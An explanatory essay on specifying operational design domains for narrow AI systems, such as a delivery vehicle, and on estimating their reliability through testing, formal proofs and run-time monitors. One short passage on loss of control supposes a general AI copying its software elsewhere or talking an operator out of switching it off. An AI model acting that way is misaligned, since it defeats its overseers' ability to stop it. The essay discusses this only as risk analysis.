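# Building AI systems for narrow, specified domains and widening those domains step by step

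## What it means for an AI system to be reliable in a stated domain

An AI system has a narrow domain when its makers intend it for a limited set of conditions, inputs and tasks, such as driving on certain streets or reading one type of medical scan. Engineers can write down the domain, gather evidence that the system is reliable inside it, keep the system from acting outside it, and then widen the domain in steps, with new evidence for each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, instead covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks or that people can adapt to do so. It excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow.

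Suppose a company runs a small driverless delivery vehicle in daylight, on dry streets the company has mapped, at 40 km/h or less. The company would like to add night deliveries later.

### The form of a reliability claim

"The vehicle is reliable" is too vague to check. A version that someone could check has this form:

> Inside domain D, system S meets requirement R with a failure rate of at most p, at confidence c, while assumptions A hold.

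For the delivery vehicle, D is daylight, dry mapped streets and a top speed of 40 km/h. S is version 1 of the software on the current vehicle. R might be that the vehicle stops before it reaches any pedestrian on a marked crossing. p might be 1 failure in 100,000 encounters with such pedestrians, and c might be 95%. The assumptions A are that the lenses are clean, the brakes work as well as they did during testing, and the encounters resemble the tested ones.

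The claim needs all six parts. Without D, it would cover a midnight snowstorm, which the company never tested. Without R, nobody can say what counts as a failure. Without p, "stops for pedestrians" could mean always, which no amount of testing can show, or usually, which is not safe enough. Ten clean encounters and ten million clean encounters both give an observed failure rate of zero, so the claim needs c to distinguish them. Without A, nobody has undertaken to check the lenses for mud. Without S, the claim could be taken to cover version 2 once it ships, although the company's evidence still concerns version 1.

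95% confidence means that if the company repeated its whole test programme many times and calculated a bound each time, at least 95% of those bounds would be true. It does not mean that the vehicle is safe with 95% probability.

A failure rate needs a unit, and its practical meaning depends on the scale of deployment. If the claimed bound is one failure per 100,000 crossing encounters, a vehicle with 200 encounters a day could fail about once in 500 days, and a fleet of 100 such vehicles could fail about once every five days. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, draws a similar contrast between one bad driver and a fleet whose vehicles all choose unsafe actions because of the same fault.

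The requirement itself can also be wrong. For example, a vehicle that never leaves the depot meets R but is useless. Engineers therefore separate verification, which means checking that the system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking that the specification meets the needs of users or society. Real requirements are often vague at first. The first global regulations for driverless vehicles require performance that matches or exceeds a competent human driver's, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Testing this requires deciding which driver to use for comparison, on which roads, and what to count.

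### Why learned systems need a stated domain

An engineer can calculate a bridge's load limit from its design, but there is no comparable calculation for a learned system. To build a system that recognises pedestrians, developers collect many labelled images and adjust the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels, rather than writing a rule. The model will also produce outputs for images unlike those samples, but this training does little to constrain them. People cannot simply read the limits off the finished model either, because, as *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) notes, they cannot fully inspect or understand the logic of such components. The stated domain therefore has to define the limits within which people can rely on the system.

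Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use, is the main reason a good test score can mislead. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which deals with image models on drones, warns that strong benchmark results do not necessarily mean a system will be reliable once deployed. It also cites evidence that foundation models (large models trained on broad data, then adapted to particular uses) can be inconsistently robust to shift even when they are specific to one domain. A narrow purpose therefore does not by itself protect a system from the effects of shift.

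The failure can also come without warning. Images from the street, unlike those used in testing, are not labelled with the right answer, so the vehicle's error rate can rise without any sign in its logs. Operators often monitor the incoming data for changes instead, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model. The paper also distinguishes shifts caused by a change in the population from those caused by a fault in the pipeline that prepares the data. For the delivery vehicle, the first might be more children on the streets once school starts, and the second a camera update that alters the colours.

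Shift can happen without the vehicle ever leaving its stated domain. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, gives the example of cameras that work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. Suppose the delivery vehicle fails in 1 encounter in 500,000 in ordinary light and 1 in 2,000 against low sun. During summer testing, low sun makes up 1% of encounters, so the overall rate is

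0.99 × 1/500,000 + 0.01 × 1/2,000 ≈ 0.7 in 100,000,

which is inside the claimed bound. In winter the share rises to 20%, and the same sum gives about 10 in 100,000, ten times the bound. The software is unchanged, and every trip was in daylight, on dry mapped streets, under 40 km/h. The company could exclude low sun from the domain, or it could set a separate bound for it. What it can't do is treat the summer average as a property of the vehicle alone.

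### Operational design domain and operational domain

In automated driving, a stated domain is called an operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples, similar to the delivery vehicle, is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph (about 40 km/h).

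The words "designed to" mean that an ODD records an intention, and SAE International presents its taxonomy as descriptive, with no requirements attached. An ODD supplies only D in the claim above. The requirement, the failure rate, the confidence and the assumptions must be stated separately.

The operational domain is the set of all conditions the system may meet, inside or outside its ODD. The delivery vehicle's operational domain includes the shower that starts halfway through a route, the traffic jam that keeps it out until dusk, and the street that a road crew dug up after the company mapped it. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), a draft standard on describing ODDs, acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover everything a vehicle meets where it operates. ISO concludes that the boundary has to be objective and that the vehicle needs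 a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the vehicle leaves the ODD.

The target operational domain is where people expect the system to operate. FAME's *Target operational domain* (2024) and BSI (2023) both note that it may contain conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD). The current operational domain is the set of conditions the vehicle is experiencing at a given moment. The standards association ASAM (2025) has published a machine-readable format that models each of these domains separately.

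Whether a system has left its operational design domain can depend on how long a required condition goes unmet. In one of SAE International's examples, a highway system that needs visible lane lines uses its map and the vehicle ahead to drive through a short stretch where the lines are obscured. It prompts a human to take over only when the lines disappear for longer.

The operational domain is larger than the operational design domain (ODD), so a company must show more than good behaviour inside the ODD. According to Hawkins, it must show that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The vehicle can do this last step by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition.

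### Statistical guarantees, formal guarantees and run-time checks

Engineers can support a reliability claim in several ways, which differ mainly in what they take for granted.

A statistical guarantee is a bound on the failure rate that holds with stated confidence if future cases resemble those sampled. This is the form that uses p and c. It suits complicated systems because the tester can treat the system as a black box and count failures. However, the guarantee depends on the mix of cases, as in the winter sun example, and *Science of Safe AI* calls such methods brittle under distribution shift. The workshop report adds that they may miss rare events, which in driving can be fatal.

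A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a requirement holds for every case in a defined set, given stated assumptions. The failure rate becomes zero and the confidence figure drops out:

for every case x in D, if A holds for x, then S meets R on x.

All the uncertainty has moved into A. Braking gives a simple example. A vehicle moving at speed v, with reaction delay t and tyre friction μ, stops within

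v·t + v² / (2μg),

where g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and μ = 0.7 for a dry road, that comes to 12.3 metres. Greater friction, a shorter delay or a lower speed only shortens it. So on level ground, with full braking and at least that much friction, the vehicle always stops within 13 metres of the point where it first registers the need to brake. Now let it rain, and let μ fall to 0.4. The stopping distance becomes 19.1 metres. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to this road.

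The braking proof also does not show that the vehicle will notice the pedestrian. There is no convenient formula for "there is a pedestrian in this image" in terms of pixels, and *Science of Safe AI* reports that formal verification often cannot handle such properties. Formal verification also scales poorly to large models. Casper and Mindermann judge that current methods cannot give strong quantitative assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, although some researchers hope to build general AI around such guarantees.

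Both kinds of guarantee depend on assumptions that can stop being true mid-trip. A run-time monitor checks during operation whether they still hold. The delivery vehicle can measure light, moisture and speed, and slow down or stop if any of them crosses a limit. But this is reliable only if the sensors work, the monitor reacts in time, and the quantities it measures reflect the actual danger. According to *Science of Safe AI*, a monitor's deeper limitation is the lack of ground truth at run time. A rain sensor can detect that the road is wet, but if the camera system misses a pedestrian, the vehicle has nothing to check the camera against unless its makers have given it an independent sensor.

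The methods therefore work better together. The company might prove the braking distance, test the pedestrian detector statistically, and monitor for rain, because rain would undermine both results. It has to know its assumptions before it can monitor them, and the workshop's participants considered making assumptions explicit crucial to reliability.

### Autonomy, generality and domain intelligence

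Restricting a system to a narrow domain limits its generality, but not its autonomy or its intelligence within that domain. Casper and Mindermann distinguish these three properties and hold that risk generally rises with each, and that systems with all three are the hardest to align or control. AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, is highly intelligent in its domain but lacks autonomy and generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but lacks the other two. Casper and Mindermann regard both as easy to control. A hypothetical self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have both high autonomy and high intelligence, but they still consider its loss-of-control risk negligible "due to low generality".

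They give little argument for this, but the reasoning is easy to supply. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop a system, and resisting people takes a range of skills. A car that can only drive, however well, cannot copy its software to another computer or talk an operator out of switching it off. The argument weakens if the car's makers build it on a general model that retains those skills.

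A narrow AI system can still fail in ordinary ways, as when a superb driving system hits a pedestrian. Narrowness helps indirectly, because when a system has one task, people have some chance of listing the conditions that matter and sampling them properly.

Different extensions also change different properties of a system. The delivery vehicle needs better perception to drive at night, but it still only drives. Letting it negotiate with customers and order its own repairs would make it more general and more autonomous, even if it never left the mapped streets.

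### The steps of the work

In order, the work runs as follows:

1. Write the domain down, in terms that a person or a sensor can check.
2. Test the system on cases from that domain and estimate how often it fails.
3. Prove whichever requirements allow a proof over the whole domain.
4. Detect departures from the domain, and decide when the system should abstain (decline to answer or act) and when a fallback should take over. A general language model needs extra confinement here, since it can do far more than its assigned task.
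5. Choose the next domain extension: which conditions, inputs, tasks or permitted actions to add, and how many at once.
6. Update the model and look for regressions, cases that the earlier version handled correctly and the new one does not.
7. Get the wider domain approved, often on the strength of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

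To add night driving, the company goes back to the first step with a new D, and some of its old evidence may no longer apply. The company can also narrow D. ISO's draft allows the ODD to shrink as well as grow during development, and Hawkins advises adding restrictions when the evidence inside the defined conditions is too weak.

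## Writing the domain down

Two engineers could read "daylight, dry mapped streets, at most 40 km/h" and disagree about whether the delivery vehicle may drive at dusk, or through a puddle an hour after the rain stops. To settle such cases in advance, engineers list the attributes that matter, set a permitted range for each, state which combinations they exclude, and write the result in a form that a computer can check.

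### Attributes, ranges and exclusions

Engineers can take the attributes from a published taxonomy. The British specification PAS 1883, BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), has three top-level groups. Scenery covers whatever does not move, such as road types, junctions, surfaces and road works. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. PAS 1883 informed the international standard ISO 34503, published as *Road Vehicles* (2023). BSI has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to ISO 34503, *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025).

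The ranges need units and a way of measuring. BSI counts ambient light above 2,000 lux as day, below 1 lux as night, and the broad band between as low light. If the company sets its minimum at 2,000 lux, its vehicle has to stop well before dark, and sometimes on a gloomy winter afternoon. A shower can vary within seconds and within tens of metres, so a rainfall figure in millimetres per hour also needs the period and area that the average covers. Even then, the vehicle may meet much heavier rain than the average.

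Under BSI's rules, a company that permits a general category accepts everything listed beneath it, so leaving out detail does not narrow the commitment. If the company allows roundabouts without specifying which types, its vehicle has to handle mini, compact, large and double ones.

Some limits apply only to combinations of attributes. In one of BSI's examples, the vehicle may use motorways, but not in rain. A yes-or-no checklist has one row per attribute and no place for such a rule, so BSI adds it in a text version. Copying a domain from one format to another can also lose limits. In BSI's worked example from the Capri trial, the checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the text version allows both without mentioning depth.

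The writer also has to decide how to treat attributes that the description omits. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) distinguishes a restrictive definition, which includes only what it lists, from a permissive one, which includes everything it does not exclude. If the writer didn't think of hail, for example, the vehicle is allowed to drive in it only under a permissive definition.

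A machine-readable version makes some of these mistakes easier to catch. ASAM released version 1.0 of its OpenODD format in April 2025. Engineers can write the inclusion and exclusion rules as structured text, as a spreadsheet or in a test-scenario language, and translate between them. Skoglund and colleagues built a template from the ISO taxonomy in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. The template accepts only lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and it has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so the user must choose left or right. Software can reject an out-of-range width or a missing entry, but it cannot check whether an unreviewed default suits the vehicle.

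### Counting the combinations

The delivery vehicle's ODD could look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Street (all mapped) | Minor road, distributor road, school zone | 3 |
| Layout | No junction, T-junction, crossroads, pedestrian crossing | 4 |
| Surface | Dry asphalt | 1 |
| Rain | None | 1 |
| Light | Above 2,000 lux, with the sun ahead, behind, to one side or hidden by cloud | 4 |
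| Nearest road user | Car, cyclist, pedestrian, animal | 4 |
| Speed | Up to 20, 20–30 or 30–40 km/h | 3 |
| Excluded combination | School zone above 20 km/h | – |

Multiplying the values gives

3 × 4 × 1 × 1 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 576 combinations.

Excluding the two faster speed bands in school zones removes 2 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 128 combinations and leaves 448. The company could test all of those, at least in simulation. But the published taxonomies are far longer than this table, and each additional attribute with four values multiplies the total by four. Ten more such attributes would bring it to about 470 million.

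Testers therefore often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every permitted pair of values from two different attributes occurs in at least one test. Each test of the delivery vehicle covers ten such pairs, because five attributes vary. Layout and light alone form 16 pairs, so the company needs at least 16 tests. If chosen well, 17 tests are enough to cover all 127 permitted pairs. With the ten extra attributes, a few dozen tests would still be enough.

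Tests should cover pairs of values because failures often occur only when two conditions coincide. *WM-Cov* (2026), which measures coverage in driving simulation, scores pairs as well as single values for this reason. But tests that cover every pair can still miss a failure that needs three conditions, such as a cyclist, a crossroads and the sun ahead. Those three attributes form 64 triples, and 17 tests cover at most 17 of them. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) allows for covering triples where needed, and adds tests at the upper and lower limits of each range.

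A pairwise set also can't give a failure rate because, as with the low winter sun, the rate depends on how often each condition occurs, which a pairwise set doesn't account for. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) adds this information to the ODD as probabilities. The engineer states how often each value occurs and how attributes depend on one another (it is warmer in summer, for instance), and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of their combinations. The company would then need two test sets, a pairwise one for finding faults and a representative one for estimating how often they cause failures.

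### The domain as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts the table's logic into mathematics. Each attribute i has a set of possible values Dᵢ. The operational domain is the set of all their combinations,

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ,

whether or not the vehicle can handle them. A specification, Spec, is a logical formula made of statements such as "speed ≤ 40 km/h", joined by "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). The operational design domain is the part of the operational domain where the formula is true:

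ODD = {x ∈ OD : Spec(x) is true}.

For the delivery vehicle, the main conditions become

The vehicle is within the specified domain if and only if the street is mapped, the surface is dry, no rain is falling, and the light is above 2,000 lux. Its speed must also be no more than 40 km/h, or 20 km/h in a school zone.

The vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when the whole formula is true for the current values. On a dry, mapped minor road at 30 km/h in 1,500 lux, the light statement is false, so the vehicle is outside. Driving more slowly would not bring it back inside, because the statements are joined by "and" and must all be true. A run-time monitor repeats this test during the trip.

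Shakeri also points out that the standards' "ODD taxonomies" describe the operational domain. Every manufacturer can draw on the same list of attributes, and each vehicle's ODD is its own subset. The model is deliberately simple and cannot express how long a condition may go unmet, so it cannot capture SAE International's example of lane lines that briefly disappear. Measurement error is another open problem. If the true light level is 1,900 lux and the sensor reads 2,100, the test result is wrong.

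### Starting from the data

The set model does not show whether developers have data for every part of the domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by defining separate domains for the aircraft, the component that contains the learned model, and the model itself. The component's domain can be larger than the model's because the component also includes the processing around the model.

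Their example is a flight envelope, the combinations of speed and altitude at which an aircraft should operate. For take-off, they give the component a range of Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and −1,300 to 15,000 feet. They suppose there are too few records of take-offs below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model to 0 feet and above. Amsterdam's main airport lies about 11 feet below sea level, so a take-off there would be inside the component's domain but outside the model's. The component would have to recognise this and handle the take-off without the model.

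The upper speed limit of Mach 0.4 may be too low, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed it during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that they will discover only in operation, in which case the real limit might be Mach 0.5.

Kaakai and colleagues sort the data a system can receive into categories. The table applies them to the model's take-off domain. The nominal, inlier and novelty examples are invented for illustration.

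| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the domain | Mach 0.2 at 2,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | A vertex of the domain, where limits meet | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Erroneous data that fall inside the domain | 3,000 metres entered as 3,000 ft |
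| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.2 at 2,000 ft with ice on the wings |

A point's category depends on the layer. Mach 0.1 at sea level is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose domain continues below sea level. Inliers and novelties are hard to detect because they pass the membership test. The altitude in the wrong unit looks like any other altitude, and a test that checks only speed and height can't detect ice.

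### Deriving the domain from records

Experts may not know the limits of a complicated domain well enough to write them down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, compute the limits from records of operation instead. Each record xᵢ that belongs to the domain becomes an anchor, with an influence that fades with distance:

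αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

The matrix Σᵢ sets how far the influence reaches in each dimension. Anchors with close neighbours reach further than isolated ones, so a single stray record adds little to the domain. The method then combines all N influences into one score,

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and counts a condition x as inside the ODD if its score is at least a threshold ζ. If two anchors each contribute 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. With a threshold of 0.992, it would take six such anchors.

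If engineers have records known to be outside the domain, the method shrinks the most influential anchors near each one until its score is low enough. It sets the threshold last, using valid records held back for this step. With a limit of 10%, for instance, a future valid case has at most a 10% chance of being wrongly placed outside the domain, provided future cases resemble the records.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on the vertical and horizontal parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 and 385,925 anchors respectively. They knew the intended ODDs, so they could check the results on a million test points. At every threshold they tried, more than 99% of the accepted points were inside the ODD. But with the 10% budget, the method accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. Half the test points came from all over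 the permitted ranges and slightly beyond, including large regions absent from the records. The method therefore tends to reject conditions that are permitted but unlike those in the records. This is the safer kind of error, but it could leave a system idle where it would have worked.

A simpler approach is to draw the tightest convex boundary around the records, but this also encloses any holes between them. In a test that cut a region out of the vertical system's domain, the convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of the test points in that region. The anchor method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had records from the excluded region.

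Neither method can determine whether a condition is safe. If pilots often flew in a dangerous condition, a domain based on their flight records would include it. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their method as a supplement to expert judgement. They have not tested it with mislabelled records or under distribution shift.

### Whether a network sees the same domain

*Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper by Ryan and McDermid from the University of York, raises a more basic objection. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and road users, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the patterns it uses to tell images apart need not match any of those terms. In the paper's example, an object detector labelled a picture of street art as a bus. A detector could make this mistake on a mapped, dry, sunlit street where every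 statement in the delivery vehicle's specification is true. The paper also cites the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost track of the pedestrian's path.

The human description works well enough for a physical component. Engineers design the part for a temperature range, and a thermometer shows when it has left that range. But the conditions that people find hard, such as fog, may not be the ones that cause a network's errors. Ryan and McDermid expect a tighter ODD or more edge cases to "plug a few more holes" at best, and worry about false confidence. They would use the human description to design the system, then probe the trained network to find where it works, and aim monitors and other safeguards at the gaps. They are unsure how feasible this is. Retraining can move the gaps,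 so a retrained network would need to be probed again.

One reply is that a domain description should describe the problem, not the network. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) defends the systems-engineering practice of analysing a problem without reference to the technology that will solve it. Streets have murals whether or not a detector can handle them. If the company let the network's abilities define the domain, it could quietly exclude everything the network handles badly. Ryan and McDermid do not go that far, since they keep the human description for design. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) also uses two levels, with an ODD for the whole system, based on experts' scenarios, and a refined one for the learned component.

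Rabe's *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* proposes linking the domain description to the data. The developer turns a plain-language ODD into a list of its dimensions, and then into a formal set of scenarios, each combining the vehicle's motion, other moving objects and the environment. The developer maps every scenario to the data points that show it, then removes data the domain does not need and collects what is missing. This mapping lets the developer search for images of a given scenario, such as a cyclist at a crossroads with the sun ahead, and may reveal that there are none. The developer can also look up which scenario an image belongs to. If there is none, either the image is outside the ODD or the description has a gap. Rabe would check whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the dataset represents the domain without bias. The paper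 is a doctoral research plan, and the trials on standard driving datasets are still to come.

Traceability connects the written domain description to the data, but it does not show what the network has learned from that data. The company could have a thousand correctly labelled images for every scenario and still have a detector that mistakes a mural for a bus. Ryan and McDermid are right that covering an ODD well with data does not prove the network works throughout it. But they have not shown that engineers can do without an ODD, and their own method starts from one.

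### Domains for general AI systems

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, carries the idea over to general models. In aviation, regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and nobody certifies a generic vehicle for every use. Khlaaf argues that assessing a general model for all conceivable tasks is just as unproductive a place to start, and proposes an assessment for each application. The proposed ODD taxonomy has five categories:

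- the application or domain;
- the users and other people involved;
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm or an attack could come;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability or language;
- assets, such as data and computing power.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise letters about patients. The application is human health. The people include the clinicians who read the summaries and the patients in the letters. The vectors include the training data, the letters themselves and the screen that displays the summary. The hospital would check whether summaries are worse for patients who write in a second language, and it would count the patient records among its assets. If it later used the same model to screen job applicants, it would need a new assessment, even though the model had not changed.

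These categories define a domain less precisely than the driving taxonomy does. A sensor can check "light > 2,000 lux", but "human health" has no such boundary, and a patient's letter can turn into a legal complaint halfway down the page. Protected characteristics identify who might be harmed, not when the model should switch off. Khlaaf's taxonomy is mainly a way to search for hazards systematically, and it doesn't specify how to estimate their likelihood. To be able to check whether a use falls inside the domain, the hospital would still have to write down which documents the model may receive and what it may do with them.

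### Common faults

Sometimes the list lacks an attribute that matters. BSI leaves temperature, humidity and hail as optional additions. ASAM asks that every attribute on the chosen list be marked as inside or outside the ODD, but this does not cover attributes that nobody listed. Engineers tend to discover a missing attribute when the system fails in conditions that the specification treats as normal. If the delivery vehicle kept braking for no apparent reason on one street at four in the afternoon, its engineers might find that a glass building reflects the sun into the camera. They could then add reflections to the list or remove the street from the vehicle's map.

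A boundary can also depend on a condition that no sensor on the vehicle measures, such as smoke, in Shakeri's example of a vehicle without a smoke detector. BSI grades snowfall by how far a person can see, with less than 500 metres counting as heavy, but notes that human visibility applies directly only to sensors that use visible light. ISO's standard does not cover how attributes are monitored, so a description can comply with it and still contain a limit that nobody can check on the road. The company can replace such a limit with something measurable, like the distance at which the vehicle's sensors pick up a known signpost, or have a human dispatcher watch for the condition.

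The easiest mistake is to specify a range that no data supports, as with the take-offs below sea level. An engineer can change "2,000 lux" to "1 lux" in a few seconds, and the file will still pass every format check. The vehicle would then be allowed to drive until nightfall even though the company has no test images from dusk. Until the company collects some, the limit should stay at the dimmest light in which it has tested the vehicle.

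## Estimating reliability inside the domain by testing

The delivery company has written down its domain and now needs evidence that, within that domain, the vehicle fails to stop in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters with pedestrians on marked crossings. The simplest evidence is a long run of encounters without a failure.

### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose the true failure rate is p per encounter and the encounters are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through n encounters without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean run would be unlikely, so the company can rule out every p that gives it less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains solves

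(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n.

To get a limit of 1 in 100,000, the company needs 300,000 encounters without a failure. One vehicle with 200 encounters a day would take about four years, and 100 vehicles would take 15 days. The vehicle also has to be much better than the claim to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 200,000 encounters on average, which is half the claimed rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 without a failure.

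*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does this calculation for deaths on US roads. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of, would need 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph. More common events require fewer failure-free miles, 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

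These benchmarks cover all US driving, including motorways and snow, so the delivery company could not fairly compare its record on slow, dry streets with them. It would need the human rate for similar streets.

The 3 in 3/n comes from choosing 95% confidence. It becomes 4.6 at 99% and 0.7 at 50%, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, according to Kalra and Paddock.

The rule also holds only if the encounters are independent. If the company replays one recorded encounter 300,000 times, it has one trial. Real encounters aren't fully independent either, since those on the same street on the same afternoon share the same light. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If each vehicle's day is a cluster of 200 encounters and ρ is 0.01, then 300,000 encounters count as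 only about 100,000 independent ones.

### When the test includes failures

If some trials fail, the test still gives an upper limit on p, but a higher one. The limit is the value of p at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%.

| Failures | 95% upper limit | Encounters needed to show 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
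| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,696,000 |

The company has to choose n in advance. Suppose it plans 300,000 encounters, sees one failure, and continues to 474,000 hoping to see no more. A vehicle with a true failure rate of one in 100,000 encounters would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. The company also can't fix the fault and discard the failure, because the repaired software is a new version and the repair may have added another fault.

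Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage needed to test a fleet that does have fatal crashes. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a fleet is only slightly safer than human drivers is even harder. If the true death rate were 20% below the human one, a test of 5 billion miles would detect the difference only half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars.

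### Failures hidden in the average

Suppose that in 1% of encounters the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and that the vehicle fails 50 times as often in these as in the rest: once in 4,000 instead of once in 200,000. The overall rate is

0.99 × 1/200,000 + 0.01 × 1/4,000 ≈ 0.75 in 100,000,

which is inside the claimed limit, although the van encounters cause a third of all the failures.

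A random sample of 300,000 encounters would include about 3,000 with a van. The company should expect 0.75 failures among them and has a 47% chance of seeing none. Even if it sees none, it has shown only that the failure rate behind vans is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the domain into parts, called strata, tests each one separately, and weights the results by how often each occurs in use. The company could stage 30,000 van encounters on a test track or in simulation. It should then expect 7 or 8 failures, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 in 1,000. If it sees 7, plus 1 failure in 270,000 other encounters, its estimate of the overall rate is

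0.99 × 1/270,000 + 0.01 × 7/30,000 ≈ 0.6 in 100,000.

Dividing the 8 failures by 300,000 would give 2.7 in 100,000, which is too high because vans were ten times as common in the test as they are on the streets.

With separate rates, the company can also recalculate the overall rate without retesting when the mix changes, as it does in winter, when low sun is more common.

Importance sampling works in a similar way but doesn't need fixed boundaries between strata. The tester draws cases from a distribution q that favours difficult ones, instead of the distribution u found in use, and corrects for this by giving each failure the weight u(x)/q(x):

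estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum of u(x)/q(x) over all failures.

If half of the company's tests involve a van, each van failure counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other failure as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 100,000 tests the company should expect 12.5 van failures and 0.25 others, and the formula gives 0.75 in 100,000 again. The method suits quantities that vary continuously, such as the distance at which the pedestrian appears. It works badly if q gives too little probability to a condition in which the vehicle often fails. The tester will then probably see no failures in that condition, and a single one would have a very large weight.

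Both methods need accurate figures for how often each condition occurs, and staged or simulated encounters are useful only if the vehicle fails in them about as often as it would on the street. Someone also has to suspect beforehand that the vans cause failures. The company can't test everything this thoroughly, because showing that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 for each of the 448 combinations in its domain description would take 134 million failure-free encounters.

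### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Some systems have to be more reliable than any practical test could show. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the requirement would take 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years.

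Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. Unlike a confidence limit, it gives a probability that the system will keep working. For an observer who starts with no knowledge and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

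When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and establishing an even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours takes 10⁹ hours of failure-free testing.

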